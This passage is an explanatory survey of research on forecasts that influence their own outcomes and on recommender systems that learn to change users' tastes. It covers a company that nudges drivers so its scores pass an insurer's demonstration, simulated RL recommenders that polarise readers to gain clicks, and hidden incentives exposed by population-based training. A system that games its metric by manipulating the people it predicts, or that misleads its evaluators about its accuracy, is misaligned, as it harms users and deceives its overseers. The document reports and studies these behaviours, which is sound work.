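| Adds 4 minutes with notifications | 25 | (4 − 4)² = 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Also pushes each driver towards the forecast | 9 | (4 − 4)² = 0 | 1 | 10 |

The company can reduce the error from 42 to 26 either by correcting the model or by changing the drivers. An insurer that sees only the 26 can't tell which the company did, even though changing the drivers makes them spend 40% longer on their phones at the wheel. Tailored notifications make drivers more alike, which reduces the error further than any model trained on the same data could. Someone who knew how much drivers normally vary would therefore find an error of 10 suspicious, but the insurer came to the company because it didn't know this.

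The nudge has to be about the right size. With a bias of −4, notifications that added more than 8 minutes would produce a larger error than sending none. A better model also needs less nudging, so a company that cheats this way still has a reason to improve its predictions.

After the sale, the insurer may notice that the scores are less accurate than they were in the demonstration. The company has little reason to keep nudging drivers once it has been paid, and the new drivers were never part of the demonstration, so the error on their scores would be 42. But forecasts often get worse when a customer starts using them, because conditions change, and the insurer might assume that this explains the error.

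An ordinary A/B test would not help either. If the insurer randomly divides drivers between two advertisements, the nudged drivers fall about equally into both groups and the effect of the nudge cancels out. Shmueli and Tafti advise customers to ask how accurate the model was in the company's first tests, before the demonstration. An error that fell from 42 in testing to 26 in the demonstration would deserve an explanation. But the insurer would have to trust the company to report the first number accurately.

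### Forecasts that influence their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the general problem of which the drivers are one case. It calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong, as when a navigation app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it.

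According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, a graph can show the outcome that each forecast would cause. If the graph's line has no jumps, it meets the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal, and a forecaster who publishes the value at that point will be right.

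Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning, where the standard theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data. They write θ for the model's settings, which in the simplest case are just the forecast, and D(θ) for the pattern of data that results when a company uses θ. The forecast's error, which they call performative risk, is then:

PR(θ) = expected error of θ on data from D(θ)

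Changing θ changes both the forecast and the data on which the company judges it, so a forecast can be "best" in two senses. A stable forecast is the best one for the data that arise while it is in use, so retraining on those data does not change it. The lowest-error forecast is the one with the smallest PR(θ) when each candidate is judged on the data it would produce. The two are the same if forecasts do not affect the data.

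### A clip that people watch because of the forecast

Suppose an app forecasts that a user will watch a certain clip with probability θ, and displays the clip more prominently the higher θ is. Her actual probability of watching is

p = 0.2 + 0.5θ

If the forecast is zero, the app gives the clip no prominence and she watches it 20% of the time, which is her uninfluenced rate. The company starts with a forecast of 0.2, which would be right if the forecast had no effect. But the app gives the clip extra prominence because of that forecast, and she watches it 30% of the time, so the company retrains and forecasts 0.3. The clip moves up again and she watches it 35% of the time. The next forecasts are 0.35 and 0.375, and the forecasts eventually settle at 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

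A forecast of 0.4 is exactly right, although she now watches twice as often as she would have without it. Her taste may not have changed. An engineer who checked the model against the log would find no error to correct, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable forecasts to echo chambers.

The forecast's expected squared error is a different matter. If she watches, the squared error is (1 − θ)², and if she doesn't, it is θ². Weighting these by their probabilities gives

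p(1 − θ)² + (1 − p)θ² = 0.2 + 0.1θ

| Forecast | Actual probability of watching | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.220 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.235 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 |

Each round of retraining brings the forecast closer to how often she actually watches, but also increases its error. The error is lowest at θ = 0 because that forecast makes her behaviour most predictable, even though it is wrong. She still watches 20% of the time, and a person who watches 20% of the time is easier to predict than one who watches 40% of the time. The error at θ = 0 is 0.20, of which 0.04 comes from the forecast being wrong and 0.16 from the variation in her behaviour. At θ = 0.4 the forecast is correct, but the variation in her behaviour alone produces an error of 0.24.

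In this case that means hiding the clip, which does not sound much like the manipulation people fear. The result reverses for a more popular clip that she would watch 40% of the time without any prominence. Then p = 0.4 + 0.5θ and the error is 0.4 − 0.3θ, which is lowest at θ = 1, where the app gives the clip full prominence and she watches 90% of the time. With this strength of influence, a company that cared only about squared error would hide every clip whose watch rate without prominence is below 25% and give full prominence to every clip above that rate.

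These extremes depend on how the company scores its forecasts. Many models use log loss, which heavily penalises confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Under log loss, the best forecasts for the two clips are about 0.18 and 0.95, compared with stable forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8. The company's forecasts are then less extreme, but it still gives up some truth to make the user easier to predict.

Ordinary retraining would not find these forecasts. A forecast of zero would have an error of 0.40 on the log that a forecast of 0.4 produces, so the company would reject it. The error would fall to 0.20 only after the company used the forecast and the user watched less. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of reducing error. Learning means fitting the data as they are, and steering means changing people's behaviour so that the data become easier to fit.

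Retraining doubled how often the viewer watched, but the software had no incentive to change her behaviour, because at each step it was only fitted to the latest data. A system would have that incentive if its forecasts were scored on what happened after they were used, or if it planned over many steps.

### Whether a company's own records reveal the influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a company might detect its influence from how its forecasts change. In the example, the first two changes in the forecast are 0.10 and 0.05. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.5, the strength of the influence. The uninfluenced rate is then 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. This method needs only two rounds of retraining and no experiment.

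The calculation assumes that nothing else is changing. Suppose the forecast has no influence, but the clip is part of a fad and interest in it rises from 20% to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%. The company's forecasts would follow the same path, and the calculation would wrongly attribute half of what people watched to the app. Hardt notes that the method fails when tastes or the strength of influence vary over time, as they surely do on a video app.

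Hardt's main result is more reassuring, because it proves that a company can stop forecasts from rising without limit by penalising large ones during training. Perdomo and colleagues had proved that retraining settles down if forecasts influence behaviour weakly enough, but a strong influence can make forecasts keep rising. If people watched a clip for 2 minutes plus 1.2 times the forecast, for example, each round of retraining would raise the forecast further. With a suitable penalty, this forecast settles at 6.7 minutes. If people watched another clip for 3 minutes plus 1.2 times the forecast, its forecast would settle at 10. Both forecasts are too low, because people would watch for 10 and 15 minutes, but they are in the right proportion. Hardt concludes that if clicks depend 90% on ranking and 10% on an item's quality, repeated retraining will eventually rank items by quality.

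This works only if the influence is equally strong for every item. Suppose that without the app's influence, people would watch clip A 20% of the time and clip B 25% of the time, but A has a striking thumbnail and gains more from a prominent position. If the influence is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, the stable forecasts are 40% and 31%, so retraining puts A first even though it is less popular. Hardt's equations for influence that differs between items allow for this. "Quality" here also means only what people would watch without the app's help. Ekstrand and Willemsen's viewer, who asks for documentaries but watches game shows, might not call that quality.

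A more reliable method is to vary the forecasts at random. If the company raised θ by 0.1 for a random half of users and they watched five percentage points more than the rest, it would know the strength of the influence, regardless of passing fads. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that the company must record its forecasts as well as what people did. If the software always gives the same forecast to people with the same data, the record may contain no comparison that separates the forecast's effect from their tastes.

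### Performative power

How far could a platform move people if it tried? *Performative Power* (2022) proposes a measure. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what she would do if the company took some action f, such as changing its ranking formula. The company's performative power is the largest average change that any available action would cause:

P = maximum over f of the average over users of E[distance between z(u) and z_f(u)]

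The E stands for expected value, which is used because people's responses are partly random. Suppose everyone behaved like the user in the first clip example and the company were at the stable forecast of 0.4. It could lower each user's probability of watching to 0.2 by forecasting 0, or raise it to 0.7 by forecasting 1. The larger change is 0.3, so the company's performative power is 0.3. This number depends on which actions and which behaviour the investigator includes.

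Performative power falls when users have alternatives. In a simple model where people spend effort or money changing themselves to get a better prediction, such as applicants trying to please a bank, two firms with perfectly interchangeable services have no performative power. Social media is less competitive than this because an app that a person's friends don't use is a poor substitute for one they do use.

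*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured this kind of power on real search engines without the companies' help. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results before displaying them, and it recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension combined a lower position with advertisements or shopping boxes, the loss reached 66%. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but the effect is too large to dismiss. If people clicked only according to fixed preferences, the order of the results would not affect their clicks.

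They studied shopping boxes because of a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate how an investigator might use the clicks experiment in such a case. Suppose a rival gets 80% of its search referrals from Google, 70% of those come while it is in the top two results, and Google can remove about 53% of those clicks by demoting it. Google can then influence 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the rival's search referrals.

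Performative power counts changes in behaviour the same way whether they help or harm users. A recommender that reliably found people films they loved would have a great deal of it, because people would follow its advice. To tell whether users are better or worse off, an investigator also needs some account of what they get from the items.

### Products that look better than they are

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) examines when a shop's superior data help its customers and when the shop can use the data to exploit them.

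In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time, at a price it chooses. Each product is either good or bad, and she learns which by using it. Only a bad product produces bad news. It eventually does so, but not while it is "glossy", which means that something about it, such as an attractive appearance or a cost that arrives late, hides its faults. Good products are never glossy. The gloss wears off at a rate ρ, so it lasts 1/ρ on average. After that, bad news arrives at a rate γ.

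Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, the platform knows no more than the user does. In the second, it can tell which products are glossy to her, because it has watched similar people buy them. Her only mistake is that she doesn't realise the platform knows this, so she reads nothing into its choice of what to offer.

A platform can use the same knowledge to help or harm a user. Suppose half of all products are good, and half of the bad ones but none of the good ones are glossy. The platform can then recognise a quarter of all products as bad. Two-thirds of the rest are good, so the platform could help her by steering her away from glossy products, which would raise her chance of getting a good one from 50% to 67%.

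Whether the platform's data helps or harms a user depends on how long a product's gloss hides its flaws. If a glossy blender breaks within a week, the platform gains little from selling it and does better by guiding her to something she will keep buying. Users, the platform and society as a whole are then better off with the data than without it. If the gloss lasts for years, she sees no sign of a problem and grows more confident in the product, while a product without gloss might soon disappoint her. The platform therefore offers the glossy one first, which raises its profits but leaves her worse off than if it had no data.

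When gloss lasts a long time, having more products to choose from makes her worse off. With the numbers above, the chance that at least one product is glossy is 44% with two products and 94% with ten, so a platform with a large catalogue will almost always have something to exploit. The published version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025), reports the same three results.

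The model has implications for feeds as well as shops. Users discover within seconds that a thumbnail is misleading, and a company that relied on such clips would soon annoy them. But they might take years to discover that a charming presenter's financial advice is bad. Viewing time would stay high throughout, so the company's forecasts that people would keep watching would be correct.

The harm depends on the user's one mistake, which is not realising that the platform can recognise gloss. If she knew, she would treat the offer itself as a warning. Her mistake is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence, because she has a false belief about why she is seeing the product. In the model she never corrects this belief, however often the platform disappoints her. Real shoppers become suspicious, and can also read independent reviews or go elsewhere, so the model probably overstates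 the harm where they have good ways of checking.

### What companies are known to have done

Companies offer forecasts of behaviour to business customers. Shmueli and Tafti mention a Google Analytics service that estimates how likely recent visitors to a website are to buy something in the next seven days, and a Facebook service that let advertisers target people by their predicted behaviour. The law professor Frank Pasquale worried that after making such a prediction, Facebook would have "a financial interest in making it true".

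Shmueli and Tafti give no evidence that Facebook or anyone else acted on such an interest, and say that providing new evidence was not their aim. They show that the tools exist. Facebook, for example, has used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. But its goal was more clicks, and software trained to increase clicks will push everyone towards clicking, including people the company expected not to click.

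The evidence that platforms can steer behaviour is much stronger. The search experiment shows that they can steer clicks, and OkCupid's false scores show that they can steer conversations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports that altering at most one recommendation in 400 on a short-video app raised total use by about 2%, and that the recommender then adapted to the change. None of these studies shows a company steering people to make its forecasts more accurate. The recent papers by Hardt and by Acemoglu and colleagues are mathematical and don't test whether any platform behaves as their models describe.

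An insurer that suspected the scheme could test for it if the company cooperated. After receiving the forecasts, the insurer could choose half of the drivers in the demonstration at random and require the company to send them only a fixed schedule of notifications for the week. If the forecasts were much less accurate for those drivers than for the others, the company's notifications had been making the forecasts come true.

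## Simulated recommenders that gain by changing users' tastes

Retraining a recommender can double how often a viewer watches a clip, even when the recommender gains nothing by changing her behaviour. A recommender that plans many recommendations ahead can gain from such a change.

Researchers have mostly studied this possibility with simulated users, whose tastes change according to rules the researchers write, so the results depend on those rules.

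### Planning beyond the next click

Suppose Ana clicks on 30% of the cooking clips an app shows her and 20% of the prank clips. Each prank clip she sees raises her chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to a maximum of 60%. Software trained to maximize the chance of her next click always shows her cooking clips, so her chance of clicking on a prank clip stays at 20%.

Reinforcement learning instead trains software on a total that includes later rewards:

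total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation (1 for a click, 0 for none), r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later clicks count. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts, and researchers call the system myopic. If γ is 0.5, an endless run of cooking clips earns a total of 0.60 on average and an endless run of prank clips 0.50, so cooking earns more. If γ is 0.9, the totals are 3.0 and 4.6, so the software earns more by getting Ana used to pranks.

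The engineers reward the software for clicks, and it learns by trial and error that showing Ana prank clips now leads to more clicks later. Nobody has asked it to change her, and it needs no model of her mind to do so. The engineers may notice only that clicks have gone up.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why recommenders gain more from some tastes than from others. An app may have more content for some tastes, and people who strongly like one kind of content engage more than people with mild preferences. The paper also reports that YouTube, Meta and others have used reinforcement learning in recommenders and significantly improved their results.

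Planning ahead can also help users. A myopic system is not rewarded for recommending an unfamiliar kind of music that a user will ignore at first and later love.

### How a training procedure exposed a hidden incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that setting γ to 0, the obvious precaution, may not be enough.

They call a change that software causes in its own data an "auto-induced distributional shift." A recommender can cause one by changing who uses it or by changing what its users like. These were two of the three explanations for the rising click rate on cooking clips. For example, a news site that promotes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and put off moderates, and people who see a false story are more likely to believe it later. Either change can make clicks easier to predict. Such shifts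 are sometimes welcome, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to brake and so makes its own prediction false.

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the software would not learn the rewarded behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. A myopic recommender might do better by driving away unpredictable users, but its training never connects its recommendations with which users it sees later, so the incentive stays hidden.

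They built two very simple tests to see which training methods keep it hidden. In one, a program repeatedly forecasts two random numbers that average zero. If its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. Forecasting their true average of zero then produces an average total squared error of 2 per round. Forecasting just over 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the error but removes 1 from the next round's, so a program that always does this lowers its average error to about 1.25 by making the first number easier to predict.

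The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should never cooperate.

Programs with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning a program's settings. It trains many copies in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The programs often failed when the population was large.

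Suppose a few programs in the population happen to cooperate. They tend to score higher when the procedure compares programs, because their own earlier moves have improved their current round, so the procedure copies them. The reward stays the same throughout and no single program looks ahead, but the copying favours programs that behave as if they were looking ahead.

Krueger and colleagues also exposed the incentive without adding this procedure. They used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, with γ set to 0 and no copying. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A program that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores, which makes the estimate of what it earns too high.

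A company could do something similar to population-based training by hand. If it runs several versions of its feed for months and keeps the one with the best engagement, it may select a version that changed its users, even if it trained every version only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Seeing a topic in the top position always raised a reader's interest in it, and readers came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict their clicks. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster, but the readership and the readers' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The simulation's rules guaranteed some change, but among systems that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based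 training had caused larger changes than equally accurate systems without it.

As a remedy, they rotated the programs among separate copies of the environment, so that when one program made its task easier, another got the benefit. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near-normal levels in most versions of the simple tests but did not work well on the simulated news site.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study software that plans ahead. They diagram causes and effects to look for an incentive to change users' opinions, and find a path from recommendations through a user's opinions to her later clicks. They call user tampering "learnable" if the software can get more clicks by changing those opinions.

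The diagram still has to include users' opinions even if the system records more clicks. In one example, Alice and Bob have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

Software "exploits" tampering when it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later opinions. This resembles the test for intent in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. With simulated users, a researcher can switch off the effect, train the software again and compare the recommendations. The definition doesn't depend on whether the change in opinion is bad, so it would also cover a music app that had learned to give beginners an easy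 introduction to jazz.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a Q-learning program recommends 30 political articles to a reader, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has recommended and how many the reader has clicked on. A "strong left" reader starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. Articles from the opposing side gradually raise her chance of clicking on her own side's, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on social media research in which seeing opposing views made people more polarised.

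The program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed the reader centrist and left-wing articles to identify her type. In the second quarter, it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed her left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often. If her chance of clicking on a left-wing article reached 75%, fifteen of them would bring about 11 clicks, nearly as many as the 12 that thirty would have brought at 40%.

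The program used the mirror-image strategy on right-wing readers and did not use a polarising strategy on centrists, whose views it could not usefully change. It used the same approach on readers it had not been trained on, so it had not just memorised the original five.

A much simpler recommender got about as many clicks. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the one that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering even though another strategy got about as many clicks. The result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing many clicks. The comparison is imperfect, because the simple recommender also polarised readers by showing them a few opposing articles by chance.

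An operator could also set out to change users' opinions. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained software with rewards designed to polarise or depolarise simulated users. Sparr does not claim that anyone is doing this, or that current technology would allow it.

One proposed remedy for accidental tampering is to estimate a user's tastes at the start, then reward the software for recommending what someone with those tastes would click on. The software would then gain nothing by changing her tastes. But if she became interested in politics on her own, it would keep making recommendations as if she weren't. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a better remedy requires understanding how people's tastes change without tampering.

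### Estimating changes in taste from logs

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies forecast how a recommender would change people's tastes before releasing it. Companies would have only old logs to base this forecast on.

They represent a user's current tastes as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*. The item's value to her is x·u, the same sum of products as in matrix factorization. They then assume a rule for how people choose from a list:

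chance of choosing x ∝ (share of the list that is x) × e^(β × x·u)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β sets how consistently people choose what they value most. If β is 0, they choose at random.

The method depends heavily on this rule. Suppose Ana sees one cooking clip and one prank clip, and the prank is worth 1 more to her. If β is 1, she chooses the prank 73% of the time. Later she chooses pranks 88% of the time. Her preference for pranks may have doubled from 1 to 2, or her tastes may be the same and β may have risen to 2. Her choices are identical in both cases, so a researcher has to know β to tell whether her tastes have changed.

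Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to read a user's history and estimate the probability that she has each possible set of tastes. Nobody can give it the right answers, because the log doesn't contain tastes. Instead, they use the choice rule to turn its estimates into predicted choices, and adjust the network until these match what users actually chose. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they repeat four steps:

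1. Estimate the user's tastes from her history.
2. Have the new recommender produce a list for someone with that history.
3. Use the choice rule to simulate what she picks.
4. Add the list and the choice to her history.

Running this many times and averaging the results gives a forecast of her tastes. A similar method uses her later behaviour to estimate her tastes when she joined, then forecasts how they would have developed under another recommender.

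They tested the method on simulated people, whose true tastes they knew. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle, so an item was worth most to a user when it pointed the same way as her tastes. Users' tastes started at around 130 degrees and changed according to an economic theory of how people choose their own preferences. Under this theory, users tended to adopt tastes that they expected their future feeds to satisfy. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose more consistently, so a recommender could get high engagement from them, especially near 270.

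Carroll and colleagues used only 10,000 short histories of lists and choices to train and test the neural network. It predicted users' next tastes almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules, and it still did fairly well when given a somewhat inaccurate choice rule. It was less accurate at estimating how particular users' tastes would have changed under a different recommender.

The recommender trained for long-run engagement drove most users' tastes towards 270 degrees. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. With a random feed, users' tastes stayed more varied and drifted mostly the other way, towards 80 degrees.

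### The distance from safe shifts

A picture of these movements doesn't show which of them are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They choose some changes that they are fairly willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σ E[x·u(policy) − x·u(safe)]

"Policy" means the recommender under test, and x is the item the user chose from its list. The term u(policy) stands for her tastes at that moment, and u(safe) for the tastes she would have had under the safe shift. E again stands for expected value, and Σ sums over every step.

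Suppose Ana's tastes are two numbers, the first for cooking and the second for pranks. At one step, the recommender has brought her tastes to (0.6, 0.8), while the safe shift would have brought them to (0.8, 0.6). She chooses a pure prank clip, (0, 1). The clip is worth 0.8 to her with her current tastes and would have been worth 0.6 after the safe shift, so this step adds 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 to D. If she had chosen a pure cooking clip, (1, 0), the step would have added 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

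D measures how much more her choices appeal to her than they would have with the tastes she would otherwise have developed. It can be negative, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A clip that is half cooking and half pranks adds nothing to D, even though her tastes have changed just as much.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts: no change from the user's initial tastes, and the change that would have happened under a random feed, which they call the natural shift. They then train a recommender to maximise engagement minus a penalty for the distance between the user's tastes and those under each safe shift. If each penalty is a third of the distance, this amounts to maximising the sum of three scores, which measure how much the chosen items appeal to the user's current tastes, to her initial tastes and to the tastes she would have had under a random feed.

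| Appeal of the chosen items to | Short-run recommender | Long-run recommender | Long-run recommender with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Carroll and colleagues report that, on the sums in the last row, the long-run recommender did 35% worse than the short-run one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. On engagement alone, the long-run recommender did best, 31% ahead of the short-run one. Its users liked what they chose, but they would have been indifferent to it with their initial tastes and mildly disliked it with their natural tastes. The distance from the natural shift is 7.49 + 1.09 = 8.58 for the long-run recommender, 3.70 for the short-run one and 0.71 for the penalised one.

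The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum, so its high score shows that the training worked, but not that its users were better off. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower (5.28 compared with 7.49), which few companies would consider slight.

A company would have to estimate these scores, since it cannot observe tastes. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on simulated users that the neural network had learned from logs, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overstated the score of the unpenalised long-run one. Its estimated sum was 7.17, more than twice its true sum of 3.36. The penalised version's estimated sum was 15.15, close to its true sum of 15.52.

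### Whether drift under a random feed is natural

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a recommender's users with people who knew about everything available and chose freely from it. No such people exist, so they use a random feed as an approximation, reasoning that it at least removes the recommender's influence over what people see.

Even a random feed changed users' tastes a lot in the simulation, because users adapted to what they expected to see. On a real app, a random feed would reflect what people upload. If 70% of the clips were dance videos, a month of random clips might make users fonder of dancing, and D would count that change as natural. Creators also make what the current recommender rewards, so a random sample of clips would still carry some of that recommender's influence.

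If recommenders disappeared, people would search, follow friends' advice and read reviews, or close the app, so a random feed doesn't represent that world either. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) treats finding a credible world without recommenders as a problem in its own right, and approaches it by comparing models of how people and items are matched.

D can depend more on the choice of baseline than on anything the recommender does. In the example with Ana, the prank clip added 0.2 to D because the baseline was the tastes she would have drifted to anyway, (0.8, 0.6). If the baseline is instead her initial tastes, and she started out liking only cooking, (1, 0), the same clip adds 0.8.

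Carroll and colleagues claim that natural shifts are fairly safe, not that they are good, and they expect the measure to penalise some harmless recommenders. It is therefore reasonable for a company to use the measure to find recommenders that change people in unusual ways, then examine the changes. The measure makes less sense as a training target, because it would penalise a recommender that helped people discover music they came to love.

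### Higher click rates and fewer favourites

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, ask whether recommenders with higher click rates are better at identifying what people like. Their benchmark, Mirror, shows a simulated user every item on its own before she uses any recommender, and records how likely she is to click on each one. The items with the highest probabilities count as her favourites. Mirror then measures how often she clicks on recommended items and what share of her clicks goes to favourites.

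One of their examples involves a choice of transport. Option A is slow and cheap, option B is fast and expensive, and option C is a decoy, a little slower and a little more expensive than A. The traveller slightly prefers B to A when she considers each alone. If the list starts with B, she clicks on 25.6% of the options she is shown, and half her clicks go to B. If it starts with A and the decoy, A looks like a bargain. The click rate rises to 26.4%, and B's share of the clicks falls to 24%.

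Zhu and colleagues then tested three ranking programs on a model of users trained on real web-search records. DeepFM and LambdaFM score each item separately, while SetRank accounts for how the items in a list affect one another. Half the training data came from a method that ranked items by users' initial preferences, and half from one that tried every possible order and used the one that got the most clicks.

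| Ranking | Click rate | Share of clicks on favourites | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6% | 84% | 1.00 |
| DeepFM | 20.1% | 75% | 1.12 |
| LambdaFM | 20.1% | 72% | 1.15 |
| SetRank | 20.3% | 73% | 1.14 |
| Order with the most clicks | 23.2% | 55% | 1.38 |

The manipulation score rises when a ranking gets more clicks than an unbiased order would, and when a smaller share of those clicks goes to favourites. It starts at 1 and cannot exceed about 7.4.

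The first and last rows support the main claim. Ordering the list for clicks raised the click rate by almost a fifth and moved many clicks away from favourites. The differences among the three programs are much smaller and show no clear pattern. SetRank got the most clicks, but LambdaFM had the highest manipulation score. The training data mattered more than the choice of program. All three programs tended to become more manipulative as Zhu and colleagues increased the share of data from the click-maximising order, so a company that trains a new model on an old model's logs may pass on the old model's manipulative behaviour.

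Another test used a model trained on a games company's records, with users who returned several times. Recommenders that used recent clicks got more clicks than those that ignored them, and a smaller share of the clicks went to users' favourites. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each user's list of favourites changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The recommender optimised most strongly for clicks scored 0.77, while one that showed people their initial favourites scored 0.65, so most of the change would have happened without any attempt to raise clicks.

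The benchmark can also count good advice as manipulation. In one simulation, items have a hidden quality, and high-quality items use up less of a user's limited time. A recommender that planned ahead steered people towards subjects with better items. For the first nine rounds it got fewer clicks than a recommender that followed users' initial preferences, but from the tenth it got more. Only 28% of its clicks went to initial favourites, compared with 67% for the other recommender. It is highly manipulative by the benchmark's measures, even though it led users to better items.

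The users in Zhu and colleagues' experiments are models trained on real people's records, though the researchers conclude that "real users" can be heavily manipulated. The records only show how people reacted to the lists they saw, so the models' predictions for unusual orders are guesses. Software that searches for the highest click rate will tend to find the orders for which those guesses are too high.

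### Asking people which tastes they want

The librarian and the decoy both draw people away from their initial favourites. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, would tell them apart by asking what users think of the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out.

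On this view, Carroll and colleagues were right to penalise some changes of taste but used the wrong test. D would penalise a recommender that taught the mushroom-hater to like mushrooms, because a random feed would never have done so, even though he would be grateful for the change. An analysis of causes can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless it includes what the person wants to become.

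People also have preferences about how they change. Someone might be happy to become interested in politics through reading, but not because an app kept showing her things that made her angry. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could forecast its effects should ask for consent first, much as film classifications warn people about what they will see. It could also show a user what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right.

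Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the main objection, that a recommender that had to respect meta-preferences could try to change those too. Someone who felt guilty about watching pranks for two hours a night might come to see it as a harmless way to relax, and would then approve of more pranks. Ashton and Franklin reply that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what a person wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they accept that serious experiences such as chronic illness can change meta-preferences, and say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could do it.

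The incentive would probably depend on how a company used the answers. If it rewarded software whenever users approved of their new tastes, the software would gain by making them approve, just as it now gains by making them click. The company could instead ask people when they join and keep using those answers, but then it couldn't recognise a sincere change of mind. It could also use the answers only to choose which systems to release, not to train them. That weakens the incentive, though Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that repeatedly selecting the best-scoring system could bring it back.

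Asking users also has practical problems. A user who reads that she likes 1970s musicals may agree because she was shown that claim, just as MovieLens users moved their ratings towards the predictions they were shown. A useful request for consent has to describe how a month of clips will affect her, which requires the kind of forecast that Carroll and colleagues have tested only on simulated people.

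### What simulated users cannot settle

In all these simulations, the researchers either specified how tastes respond to recommendations or used a model to infer it from logs. Simulated readers in Krueger and colleagues' work always become more interested in what they see, while those in Kasirzadeh and Evans's move away from what they see if it comes from the other side. Both patterns may occur in real people, but they would lead a recommender to opposite strategies. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would exploit the incentive to change users' tastes, and that real settings may differ.

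Simulations can therefore show that a training method will find and use a way of changing people if one exists, but not whether one exists on a given app or how large its effect would be. Thirty political articles polarised the simulated readers because Kasirzadeh and Evans chose how fast those readers would polarise. The 35% figure describes simulated people placed on a circle with two points that attract them. Rystrøm, by contrast, had ratings from real Amazon customers but no record of what Amazon had recommended to them.

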